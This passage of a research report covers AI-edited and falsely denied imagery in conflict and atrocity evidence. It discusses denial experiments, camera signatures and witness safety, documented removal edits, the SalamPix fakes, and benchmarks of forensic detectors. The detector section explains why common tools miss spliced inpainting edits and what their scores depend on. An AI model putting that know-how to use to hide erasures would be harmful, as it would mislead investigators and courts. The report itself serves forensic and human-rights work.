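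Tahaqaq, a Palestinian fact-checking observatory, had traced the picture to Shalha by the next day, and he confirmed that the third leg had been added (*As part of the “Pallywood” campaign*). It also found the wounded man in an Al Jazeera video. *Viral photo of injured 'three-legged' Gazan man is edited* (Shah, 2024) compares the picture with the same video, in which the man has two legs. Alimardani and Rigot credit the open-source investigator Tal Hagin with tracing the original too.

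They also say the editor used AI, while Shah attributes the leg to digital editing tools and says AI did not generate the picture. Both could be right, because an inpainting program can add a leg to a real photograph, but none of these accounts establishes which tool the editor used.

The verification was fast and relied on two independent sources, the photographer and a second camera. The doctored version kept circulating anyway, so faster checking would probably not have solved the problem.

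People who deny injuries have used similar methods elsewhere. Misbar's *Mohammed Mushtaha Caught Between Pro-Israeli and Pro-Palestinian Misleading Narratives* (2026) describes accounts using altered images to claim that Mahmoud Abu Foul, a former Palestinian detainee who had gone blind, could still see. Others have denied injuries without editing images. Poynter (2023) reported that posts that year used a photograph of a different young man to accuse a teenager in Gaza who had lost a leg of faking the injury.

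### Experiments on politicians' denials

Cases like these show that false denials spread, but not how many people believe them. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant saw a real news story, as text or video, about one of four politicians who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, and others saw an invented statement calling the story fake or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

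The table shows how much support changed compared with no response. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. A change of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this kind of research.

| Story | "Hard to know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant change | No significant change |
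| Video, November 2022 | No significant change | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the text and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either false claim cut this to between 32% and 34%. In a later experiment, participants were asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark. With no response, 44% believed it, compared with 36% and 35% after the two claims. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, had found no clear effect on belief. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response.

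In one experiment, claiming that nobody knows what is true won more support than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations. It also won more than a plain denial, but that difference was 0.06 standard deviations and could easily be chance. This weakens the argument that AI has given liars a new defense, because "that's fake" may work little better than "I never said that".

Much atrocity evidence is video, so the video results are fairly reassuring, but they are now four years old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, and video generators have improved greatly since. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness might explain why one claim worked against video in 2022, though the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. They did not test photographs. An American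 judging a politician's offensive remark is also in a different position from a juror or a foreign reader judging a massacre.

### Mock jurors and a video from Yemen

The Swansea project, TRUE, studies material closer to atrocity evidence. It examines trust in "user-generated evidence", meaning recordings people make on their own devices that may end up in court. It runs from 2022 to 2027, according to Swansea University's *The impact of deepfakes on trust in user-generated evidence* (2022), and combines a study of trials with online experiments and mock juries. The researchers set out to test whether the main danger is real footage being dismissed as fake, rather than fake footage reaching court.

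In September 2023 the project filmed a fictional criminal trial, with Howard Morrison, a former ICC judge, presiding. The evidence included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. Researchers showed the film to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. Deepfakes were not central to the deliberations, and the jurors spent more time on whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt. They hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it was not there to testify.

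This counts against the project's own hypothesis, at least for a trial with a credible expert. But Jenkins and colleagues do not report the number of jurors or whether the defence called the video a deepfake, the situation WITNESS fears most. The project's review of real cases also found that parties rarely made this accusation, and the attempts it describes failed.

Another TRUE experiment gave people feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes, in the hope of reducing overconfidence. Their accuracy did not improve, and they became more inclined to suspect later videos. Training or public warnings about removal edits could well have the same effect.

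The evidence so far suggests that false denials do more damage in public debate than in court. A court can wait for an expert and hear both sides, while most people who saw the Minab photograph presumably gave it a few seconds. The doubt also makes more work for investigators. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had slowed his team's investigations but had not fundamentally changed them.

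### Witnesses who cannot pass the test

Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, argue that responding to false denials by demanding stronger proof from everyone could hurt the communities who filmed the evidence. They use two cases from the work of WITNESS, where Okeowo is an associate director.

On 20 October 2020, Nigerian security forces opened fire on protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos. Catherine Obianuju, known as DJ Switch, broadcast the shooting live on Instagram. The army first said its soldiers were not there, then admitted they were. The information minister accused DJ Switch of spreading fake news, and the government maintained that nobody had died. On 18 November, CNN published an investigation that corroborated the protesters' videos and linked bullet casings from the scene to weapons the Nigerian military commonly used.

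Many activists felt vindicated. Hamilton and Okeowo also saw a problem, because the protesters had plenty of footage but needed a rich foreign news organisation to make people believe it. The denials did not depend on AI. A digital signature on the livestream would not have settled whether the soldiers had fired live rounds, which CNN investigated partly by examining the casings.

The other case concerns Myanmar, where the military attacked the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in 2017. WITNESS and the news site Rohingya Vision set up an archive of videos and trained Rohingya people to run it. They knew, for example, that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were separate places, which an outsider might have mistaken for two spellings of one name. The military had bulldozed some villages and built bases on the land, and Google Maps used the government's names, so the archive's team asked people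 who remembered the villages to go there and send back coordinates.

Much of what made these videos useful came from people's memories, which a purely technical test would miss. Hamilton and Okeowo accept that some communities need advanced tools, but think most have a greater need for basic skills such as reverse image searching and for support in their own languages. They do not want the standards of international courts to become the only way to establish the truth.

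The same problem could arise with signing at capture. Suppose an archive receives 1,000 genuine videos and 100 doctored ones, and none of the doctored ones has a valid camera signature. If phones signed 5% of the genuine videos, 950 genuine videos and 100 doctored ones are unsigned. An unsigned video is then about 90% likely to be genuine, almost the same as the 91% for the whole collection. If phones signed 90% of the genuine videos, only 100 genuine videos are unsigned, so an unsigned video is as likely to be doctored as genuine.

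As signing becomes more common, judges have more reason to doubt people whose videos are unsigned, who are likely to be those with old or cheap phones. A judge can reduce this unfairness by asking how common signing was where the video was filmed. If hardly anyone in the town had a phone that could sign video, a missing signature means very little, however common such phones are in richer countries.

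When C2PA was new, WITNESS (2021) said that provenance tools should be optional, should not be based on identity, and should not become a legal or practical requirement for being trusted. Alimardani and Rigot now recommend building provenance into cameras and editing software by default, which is hard to reconcile with these conditions. A person could still switch it off, but doing so will look suspicious once nearly everyone else leaves it on.

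### Signatures and the safety of the witness

In January 2026, during Iran's crackdown on protesters, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone whose camera roll contained protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot write that WITNESS received photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz from contacts in Iran. The pictures showed only the ground, because anyone who raised the phone higher risked being seen.

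An investigator can do very little with a picture of a pavement, because it shows no skyline or shop sign to match. A signed time and location would make the picture much more useful, but police who obtained the file could also learn where and when the photographer took it.

Supporters of signing reply that a signature does not have to include a name. A certificate can identify the camera's maker instead of its owner, and Apple promises photographers anonymity. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

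Leaving out the name is a good answer to the crudest version of the worry, but it does not always make a picture untraceable. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, police who found a holiday photograph on its owner's public profile could connect the owner to an anonymous picture of a shooting. In July 2026 WITNESS published a report on such risks in C2PA's system. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, the report works through seven scenarios and covers identity disclosure, behavioural profiling and surveillance.

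Anonymity is also a drawback in court. The TRUE jurors were uneasy because they could not hear from the person who filmed the airstrike, and a signature that did not name the filmer would not have changed that. An organisation such as eyeWitness can vouch for how it handled a file, but not for the event recorded in it.

WITNESS has tried to deal with these problems from inside C2PA. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS joined at the start in 2021 and helped write guiding principles that cover privacy and possible misuse. It could then point to principles the companies had already accepted, instead of arguing about values each time a technical question came up. WITNESS also co-chairs a task force on threats and harms, and led an assessment that lists 38 possible harms, after consultations in cities including Nairobi,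 Bogotá and Bangkok.

Its power is limited because much of the advice on privacy is in guidance that companies are free to ignore. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory wrote that it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give the harms any priority over commercial pressures. They proposed an independent body, still only an idea in June 2025, that could examine products that follow the standard but endanger people, and recommend penalties such as revoking a certificate.

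WITNESS stays involved because it accepts that reliable provenance also protects true evidence, which is the strongest reply to its own objection. If a camera had signed the Minab photograph and platforms had displayed the record, anyone could have checked within seconds when it was taken. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war, since most phones don't sign pictures and most platforms don't show the records. Wider adoption would help people who want to check a picture, but it would do less about people who keep sharing one after a fact-checker has exposed it, as happened with the third leg.

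### What researchers could measure

Some of this disagreement is about values. Experiments cannot determine how much danger a witness should accept in exchange for stronger proof, or who should lose when neither side can prove its case.

Other parts are empirical, and researchers could test them by adapting the design that Schiff and colleagues used. They would show people genuine atrocity footage with and without a claim that AI made it, and with and without a valid signature. The results would show whether false denials work against today's video, whether signatures protect against them, and whether people trust footage less if it has no signature. Repeating the experiment with judges would be especially useful, because the fear that strict tests will exclude honest witnesses is largely a prediction about what judges will do.

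Whether denial is a greater danger than erasure is also partly a factual question. But counting known cases would be misleading, because a false denial has to be public to work and a removal edit does not.

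## How much erasure has been found in conflict imagery

There appears to be no published, confirmed case of anyone using generative AI to remove a person, a weapon, a body or a grave from a picture of an atrocity. Reporters and researchers have found removals in military and war imagery, but the people who made them seem to have used older methods, mostly copying trees or ground over what they wanted to remove. Confirmed uses of AI are far more often additions, "enhancements" or invented scenes.

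### Removals from maps and aerial images

The altered picture of Volkel Air Base is probably the most careful removal on record. Kristensen (2013), in *Nukes in Europe*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that Google Earth had blurred the whole base because an old Dutch law required companies to obscure military and royal sites in aerial photographs. He used a credit card to buy a sharp picture from AeroGRID, a company part-owned by Google's Dutch image supplier. AeroGRID did not tell him that the picture had been altered. Whoever painted over the weapons storage area had connected invented forest roads to the real access roads, which would otherwise have led nowhere.

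Kristensen exposed the edit by overlaying the picture he had bought with a Bing Maps photograph that clearly showed the storage area. By the time he published, Bing had switched to a newer photograph in which the storage area was missing too. Anyone who made the same comparison after that would have found that the two pictures matched, though both were false. The edit predates today's generative editors by years, so somebody almost certainly made it by hand or with simple copying tools.

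On Naver Maps, a military area in Yongsan, Seoul, was covered with forest copied from other trees, which didn't require AI. Strick first shared that example in 2022. Israel has replaced several military facilities on its official map with fake farms and desert, according to FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026).

In the newest case, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported on 17 August 2026 that copied forest covered a missile site on Yandex's map near the Kronstadt naval base, outside St Petersburg. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site* shows Yle's comparison of the Yandex picture with one that a Planet satellite took on 4 August. Marko Eklund, a former Finnish intelligence officer, called the edit sloppy and thought it resulted from an administrative order. Before this edit, Yandex had mostly blurred sensitive places, and a Nordic-Baltic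 investigation had counted 119 blurred sites near Russia's northwestern border.

Accounts of Yle's report differ on whether the missiles are still there. Euromaidan Press writes that the battery still appears on Google, Apple and Microsoft maps. According to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026), those maps show it only in images from before April 2026, and Yle suggested that the mobile launchers had since moved. If they did move, the newer images without launchers are genuine and only the forest Yandex added is fake.

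All of these edits protected military secrets, and none is known to have hidden a crime. But the same methods would also hide a burial site, and governments can get map companies to use them. In 2024, for example, a Moscow court ordered Yandex to mask an oil refinery at Ryazan. FAS says most map censorship so far has been easy to spot, but warns that AI tools, such as the image generator Google briefly offered inside Google Earth, could make removals much harder to notice.

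### A war photograph from Syria

On 29 September 2013 Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer working for the Associated Press (AP), photographed a Syrian opposition fighter sheltering from gunfire in the village of Telata. A colleague's video camera lay on the ground in the left corner of the frame. Contreras copied other parts of the background over it before he sent the picture to an AP photo desk, Poynter (2014) reported.

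AP's rules forbid adding anything to a photograph or taking anything out. Colford's *AP reacts to alteration of photo* reports that the agency cut ties with Contreras in January 2014, only after he admitted the edit. AP then re-examined nearly 500 of his other photographs. Santiago Lyon, its director of photography, was satisfied that Contreras had altered none of them, but AP stopped licensing any of them.

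The camera that Contreras removed had no bearing on who was fighting whom, but he could have covered a rifle on the same patch of ground in the same way. One of the world's largest news agencies held the altered photograph for more than three months, and there is no sign that its staff noticed the edit in that time.

### Additions and enhancements

The Tehran Times picture of a wrecked American radar is a typical AI addition. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. Dawn reported that a row of cars also stood exactly where it had a year earlier, although a strike had supposedly just destroyed the site. The AI tool used is unknown. Iran had attacked the base, and satellite pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus show the actual damage, so the fake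 showed something that had partly happened.

Russian sources have added soldiers to videos. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted at least 35 suspect videos between June and August 2026 in its report *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Most were presented as showing Russian troops raising flags in towns that Russia had not captured. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of the 35 with high confidence. Matching the buildings to a map did not expose the fakes, because the editors had used real footage of the towns. Observers noticed soldiers of impossible height and a flag that melted into a roof.

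An enhancement is a real picture that someone has asked an AI program to sharpen or improve. In January 2026, US federal immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. Several videos show him holding a phone before officers tackled him. Someone ran a blurry frame through an AI program, and some viewers of the result mistook the phone for a handgun. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add.

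The program also deleted the head of a kneeling officer. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the picture with the video and found that the officer's hands were also missing. This apparently accidental edit is the closest thing to a confirmed AI removal from a picture of a killing. A missing head is hard to overlook, but people without the video would have had little chance of noticing if the program had instead turned a half-visible pistol into a fold of cloth.

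Other enhancements have exaggerated real events. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq in which AI had made the flames and smoke much larger. It also describes a sharp photograph of an American pilot in Kuwait with four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found an earlier version on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical.

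### The SalamPix pictures

The SalamPix affair is more worrying for archives than a fake on social media because the pictures arrived through normal news channels, with captions and agency credits.

SalamPix, an Iranian picture agency, supplied Abaca Press in France, which distributed the pictures to agencies in other countries. They reached ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, and the German services dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. Newspapers and broadcasters bought the pictures from these agencies. ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur's *A question of trust*. Nobody can check that many by hand, so agencies generally vet a partner once and then trust what it sends. German courts give some legal protection to publishers that rely on a recognised agency without checking each item.

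The Belgian agency Belga told ANP that something was wrong with the SalamPix material. ANP examined the metadata, ran forensic checks, and in early March 2026 withdrew about 1,000 Iran-related photographs. It warned the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the fakes. Other agencies also blocked SalamPix, and some sent "kill notices", which tell customers to stop using a picture.

The magazine Der Spiegel, which had also published SalamPix pictures, sent five suspect ones to the German forensics company Neuramancer. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that Neuramancer judged three likely to be AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. Neuramancer also found traces of the AI tool Flux 2 in a picture of an explosion in Tehran, and found no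 problem with one of Iranian schoolgirls. Flux 2 can edit a photograph as well as generate a whole scene, so the traces do not show how much of the explosion picture was real.

An Iranian photographer admitted that he had taken images from a platform belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and put them into the agency's system without disclosing their source. His admission explains how some of the pictures got in, but not who made them. The Guards had also fooled Agence France-Presse in 2008 with a doctored photograph of a missile launch, in which an extra missile had been added to hide a misfire.

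*Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports more examples from the broadcaster DW's review of its own coverage. A street scene in Tehran had meaningless writing on a wall and a car. A gunman supposedly firing on protesters on 8 January 2026 wore mismatched shoes. A SalamPix picture dated November 2022 had deformed fingers and misaligned windows, which the report attributes to the AI programs of that time. If that is right, and the picture was distributed around that date, it went unchallenged for more than three years.

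The figure of 1,000 is the number of photographs withdrawn when ANP blocked the entire supplier, and some of them may well be genuine. RTL, Der Spiegel and DW identified roughly ten fakes between them, possibly with some overlap. Baig and Kietzmann write that some SalamPix images were digitally altered rather than generated from scratch, but none of the published examples is a removal. Most of the giveaways were mistakes in things that AI had drawn, such as shoes, lettering and fingers. A picture with an officer erased from an empty stretch of road would not have contained any of these mistakes.

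It makes sense for a news agency to withdraw everything from a bad supplier, but an evidence archive should keep the files and restrict access to them. Some of the photographs may be genuine, and even the fakes could help prove who made them.

### Rare or unnoticed

| Case | Change | Means | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkel, reported 2013 | Removal | Manual painting or copying | Another provider's picture |
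| Syrian war photograph, 2013 | Removal | Copied background | The photographer's admission |
| Yongsan, shared 2022 | Removal | Copied forest | Other providers' pictures |
| Kronstadt, reported 2026 | Removal | Copied forest | Repeated trees and a satellite picture |
| Tehran Times radar, 2026 | Addition | AI | The original Google Earth picture |
| Pretti frame, 2026 | Enhancement, with an accidental removal | Google AI | The original video and a watermark |
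| SalamPix, 2026 | Mostly invented scenes | AI and manual editing | A tip, then metadata and forensic checks |

Nobody needed forensic software to expose the four deliberate removals. In three of them an investigator had another picture of the same place, and Contreras confessed. This makes it hard to estimate how common removals are, because the number of known cases depends on two things:

known cases = edits made × chance of discovery

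Removals could be ten times as common as additions and still make up fewer of the known cases. For example, if half of 100 additions and 1% of 1,000 removals were discovered, the public record would contain 50 additions and 10 removals. These numbers are invented, but the real discovery rates could easily differ that much.

There are some reasons to think AI removals are rare. People who want to suppress incriminating footage can keep it private, delete it or cut it before the killing starts if they control it, and call it fake if they don't. Propaganda also tends to need a visible success, such as a burning base or a flag on a roof, and an editor fakes that by adding things to an image rather than removing them.

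Fact-checkers would probably also have caught some removals by now if they were common in widely shared pictures. They routinely search for earlier versions, which is how they exposed the third leg in the Al Shifa photograph and the sharpened picture of the pilot. An earlier version would show a removed person just as clearly. Alimardani and Rigot discuss AI and atrocity denial in Gaza, Iran, Sudan and Ethiopia's Tigray region, and their examples include fakes, altered pictures and false accusations but no confirmed AI removal. Inpainting in the video of the June 2025 strike in Tehran is still only suspected.

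However, the search for fakes has limits. WITNESS leads a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and human rights workers with forensic experts. Its review, *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), concluded that the ability to detect AI deception "continues to lag". People also have to suspect a picture before they send it to the force.

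Photojournalism contests offer better evidence that removals escape notice, because their organisers have checked pictures that nobody had complained about. World Press Photo, which runs the best-known contest, forbids entrants to add or remove people or objects and compares entries with the original camera files. In 2010 its judges gave the sports photographer Stepan Rudik a prize before anyone had seen his originals. The organisers later requested them and found that an element was missing from one picture, according to Photoxels' *Image alteration results in World Press Photo disqualification*.

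In 2015 the World Press Photo contest rejected about a fifth of the entries in its penultimate round. According to Poynter (2015), its managing director, Lars Boering, wrote that some photographers had removed small details to "clean up" an image, while others had adjusted the tones too much. A year later the contest disqualified 29 of 174 finalists, seven for cloning and 22 for extreme processing, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*. The sports juror Bob Martin describes retouching so good that only experts with the raw files or negatives could detect it, in *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* from 1854 Photography.

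Seven out of 174 is 4%, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for an archive of atrocity footage, because the contestants wanted more attractive pictures and cloning can add things as well as remove them. The useful finding is that experienced judges looked at these pictures, many of them presumably for a long time, and still needed the originals to find what was wrong.

The picture industry's estimates do not show how common erasure is. BVPA's *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), a position paper from the German picture agencies' association, describes manipulated images in the press as isolated cases, but the association's members sell pictures and have an interest in the public trusting them. Kaptur reports a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover, in which 23.6% of media outlets reported having unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from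 18.6% a year earlier. The survey did not count removals, and it could not include mistakes that the outlets had not discovered.

Both explanations are probably right, for different kinds of material. AI removals are likely uncommon in famous photographs that thousands of people have copied, because someone would have found the original. For videos that only a militia filmed and posted, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that removals are rare, because there may be nothing public to compare the videos with.

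### An audit of an archive

An archive could learn more by applying World Press Photo's method to a random sample of its own files. Checking only the files that already look suspicious would not show how much erasure there is in the rest.

For each file, the auditors would look for an earlier or independent version, such as the original on the filmer's phone, a copy that another archive downloaded sooner, or a second camera's view of the same moment. According to All About Photo's *What happened at the World Press Photo contest*, the contest's technicians align the original and the entry on a screen, flip between them and enlarge the details, and two technicians check each picture separately. An atrocity archive could use software to find the differences and have people review them, since many would be harmless results of cropping, captions and platform conversion.

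The auditors should also plant some removals of their own, without telling the reviewers which files they changed. If the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted removals, the archive knows that they miss about a fifth of such edits.

If the reviewers then compare n files and find no genuine removals, a standard approximation gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (n × share of planted edits found)

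If reviewers checked 3,000 files, caught 80% of planted edits and found no other removals, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.125% at 95% confidence. That would rule out widespread removal, but a collection of 15 million items could still contain almost 19,000 cases. If the true rate were 1%, the reviewers should find about 24. Finding that many in files nobody had questioned would be strong evidence that erasure goes unnoticed.

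The hardest part of auditing conflict imagery for erasure is obtaining the originals. World Press Photo can disqualify a photographer who won't hand over the camera file, but an archive has no such power over a militia. People who have removed something are also the least likely to share the original, so an audit that relied on volunteered originals would undercount edits. The auditors would have to report how many files they could not compare with an original, and give separate results for material from perpetrators, victims and bystanders.

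Seized phones would help most with finding removals in perpetrators' footage, since they may hold the originals of videos posted online. Police and prosecutors already examine phones for other reasons, so they could record any removals they find with little extra work. However, phones seized in criminal cases are not a random sample either.

Map services would be easier to audit. Researchers could choose several thousand places at random in a conflict zone and compare each service's image with the satellite operator's copy of the same scene. The people who found the Volkel, Yongsan and Kronstadt edits were looking at military sites, where they had reason to expect secrecy. A random sample would also include villages and fields that nobody has thought to check.

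## Whether a removal can be detected from the image alone

An examiner may have nothing except the suspect file, as with a video that only a militia filmed or a ministry's picture of an empty field. How much the examiner can learn from it depends largely on how the editor made the removal and on what has happened to the file since.

### The examiner's best case

Suppose somebody erases the officer from a photograph of the yard and destroys the original. Police obtain a full-size copy of the edited photograph that no platform has converted, and later seize the phone used to take the original.

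Sensor noise probably gives the examiner the strongest test. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, and the differences stay much the same for years. Engineers call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). In simplified form:

recorded value = light × (1 + k) + random noise

Each pixel in a phone's camera has a small, fixed difference in sensitivity, so one pixel might record about 101 where an average pixel records 100. Random noise hides this difference in any one pixel, but an examiner can estimate the whole pattern by averaging dozens of other pictures from the phone. The examiner then checks whether each part of the suspect photograph follows the pattern. A patch of wall that a diffusion model generated should not follow it. The test needs a fairly large patch and works poorly in very dark or overexposed areas. The examiner also needs the phone,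 or a good number of pictures from it, to estimate the pattern.

Compression leaves another trace. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, turns each block into numbers that describe its detail, and rounds those numbers to save space. Saving a picture twice rounds them twice. If the first save rounds to multiples of 10 and the second to multiples of 7, a 37 becomes 40 and then 42. A newly generated patch goes through only the second save, so a 37 there becomes 35. A single number can't show that a patch was added, but over thousands of blocks, numbers rounded once and numbers rounded twice form different patterns, and software can map where they differ. When a platform converts the photograph, it rounds all the numbers again and the difference fades.

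Shadows are less sensitive to compression. If a scene has one light source, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points on their shadows all meet at one point in the picture. An examiner can draw these lines for a post, a truck and a man, and if the man's line misses that point, somebody probably added him. If the man was removed instead, the examiner can't draw his line, so the test helps only if the editor left his shadow behind or the new background contains a shadow that points the wrong way.

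Researchers also train neural networks to detect edits, using large numbers of real and altered pictures. Some give the whole picture a single score, while others, known as localization tools, map the pixels that were probably altered. Neither kind needs the camera that took the picture, so they are the only realistic way to screen a large archive.

### What whole-picture detectors respond to

Nebioglu and colleagues tested detectors on fully regenerated pictures and on spliced ones, where only the new patch differs from the original photograph. They assembled 30,000 sets of three images, each with a real photograph and both altered versions of it. The photographs showed faces, city streets, rooms and everyday scenes. The researchers saved all three versions in the same way so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

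A detector that recognises generated content should do about equally well on both altered versions, because the patch is the same, but most of the 16 systems did not. The table shows six of the 16. The tests used equal numbers of real and altered pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy, fully regenerated | Accuracy, spliced | Spliced pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
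| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.4% |

UnivFD's performance did not drop, but only because it was already poor on the regenerated pictures. B-Free looks much better than the rest, but its average depends on large edits. When the patch covered less than 5% of the picture, B-Free caught 95% of the regenerated versions and 51% of the spliced ones. Both versions contain an identical patch, so the general difficulty of detecting small patches cannot explain this gap.

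Corvi2023, a detector of AI-generated images, responds to the loss of fine noise across the whole picture, which happens when the editing model passes it through an encoder and decoder. Nebioglu and colleagues separated this effect from that of the generated content. The detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of real photographs that had only been passed through the encoder and decoder. It flagged 89% of the regenerated pictures, and 88% after the researchers put the real content back into the altered area. In another test, they hid the altered area, and the detector was as accurate as on the full picture.

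These detectors were therefore mostly right about the regenerated pictures for a reason that had little to do with the edit. As a result, they can miss an erased officer in a spliced picture and flag a genuine photograph that someone only sharpened with an AI program. Common editing software splices to preserve image quality, so a person may well produce a spliced picture, which is harder to detect, without trying to avoid detection.

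Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that classical noise tests fail on spliced pictures because splicing keeps the camera's noise pattern in the background. This seems too pessimistic when the examiner has the phone that took the picture. They measured the pattern only outside the patch, and the patch itself should still lack it.

People did worse on spliced pictures too. Each of 153 participants in ten countries saw 20 pictures, one at a time, with no time limit. They identified 63.8% of the regenerated pictures as edited and 56.2% of the spliced ones. The difference was 15.5 percentage points for pictures of faces and 0.6 points for indoor scenes, where it could easily be chance. Regeneration slightly distorts faces outside the patch, and viewers apparently noticed that.

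Nebioglu and colleagues describe participants' 56.2% detection rate for spliced pictures as close to guessing, which somewhat understates how well they did. Participants called only 28.4% of the real photographs edited, so they were about twice as likely to suspect a spliced picture as a real one. That is still far too unreliable to settle whether a man stood by a wall. A reviewer who checks a detector's results by eye may also share some of the detector's weaknesses.

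### Partial remedies

Training detectors on spliced pictures helps, but only partly. A network that Nebioglu and colleagues trained only on regenerated pictures reached 95.2% accuracy on new regenerated pictures but 56.7% on spliced ones. Training on an even mixture of the two gave 88.8% and 68.1%. Accuracy was only 57.8% on spliced pictures from FLUX.1, an editing model whose output was not in the training data.

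B-Free improved less. Further training on spliced pictures raised its accuracy on them from 81.1% to 84.7%, but its accuracy was only 65% on those with small patches. Extra training on regenerated pictures lowered its accuracy on spliced ones to 62.8%, presumably because it learned to depend even more on the background.

Each tenfold increase in data added only about 7.5 percentage points, so the researchers think detectors need a different design, such as one that learns to assess each small part of a picture separately. They also trained networks to locate the altered area, which brought small but consistent gains.

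### Tools that look for the patch

All of those systems were built to assess a picture as a whole. Mareen and colleagues tested eight tools that try to locate the edited area and got nearly the opposite result. The best ones did well on spliced pictures but failed on regenerated ones.

They scored each tool with a measure called F1, which combines missed pixels and false ones:

F1 = 2 × correctly marked pixels / (pixels marked + pixels actually altered)

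If an editor changes 1,000 pixels and the tool marks 1,000, of which 750 are right, F1 is 0.75. A perfect map scores 1.

| Tool | Spliced | Fully regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The other five tools scored below 0.2 even on spliced pictures. A likely reason for the pattern is that regeneration removes the local seams these tools look for.

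An examiner should therefore run both kinds of tool. A whole-picture detector might catch the officer's removal if the editor regenerated the photograph, and CAT-Net might outline where he stood if the editor spliced it. This outlook is much more hopeful than the results for the commercial services alone.

Mareen and colleagues calculated F1 only on altered pictures, however, so the scores don't show how often a tool marks a patch in a genuine one. CAT-Net relies on compression traces, which weaken when a platform converts a picture. Mareen and colleagues found that AI upscaling, which people routinely use to sharpen pictures, also weakened the traces considerably. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) reports scores generally under 0.7 for existing tools on AI-edited pictures, lower than CAT-Net's. It proposes a rival method that prepares pictures before anyone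 edits them, which does not help with existing footage.

Additional training can make localization work on regenerated pictures. When Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor on examples from nearly all the editing models in their test, its average score on regenerated pictures in which a model had redrawn an object rose from 0.22 to 0.72. When they trained it only on examples from the FLUX.1 models, it scored 0.10 on objects that Stable Diffusion 2 had redrawn. An examiner rarely knows which program an editor used, so the lower score may be more realistic.

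Mareen and colleagues trained a version of TruFor on pictures in which the editing model had redrawn an object. When they gave it a picture of a tennis player in which the model had altered a sign in the background, it marked the unaltered tennis racket and missed the sign. A tool that has learned to mark prominent objects may do badly on a removal, where the altered area is a plain stretch of wall or ground. Adding randomly placed patches to the training pictures reduced the problem.

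### Small patches

In December 2025, Pandolfini and colleagues published a larger test of whole-picture detectors, with 337,272 altered pictures and 30,620 real ones. They had trained the detectors only on real photographs and fully synthetic images, and wanted to know whether the detectors could also recognize local edits.

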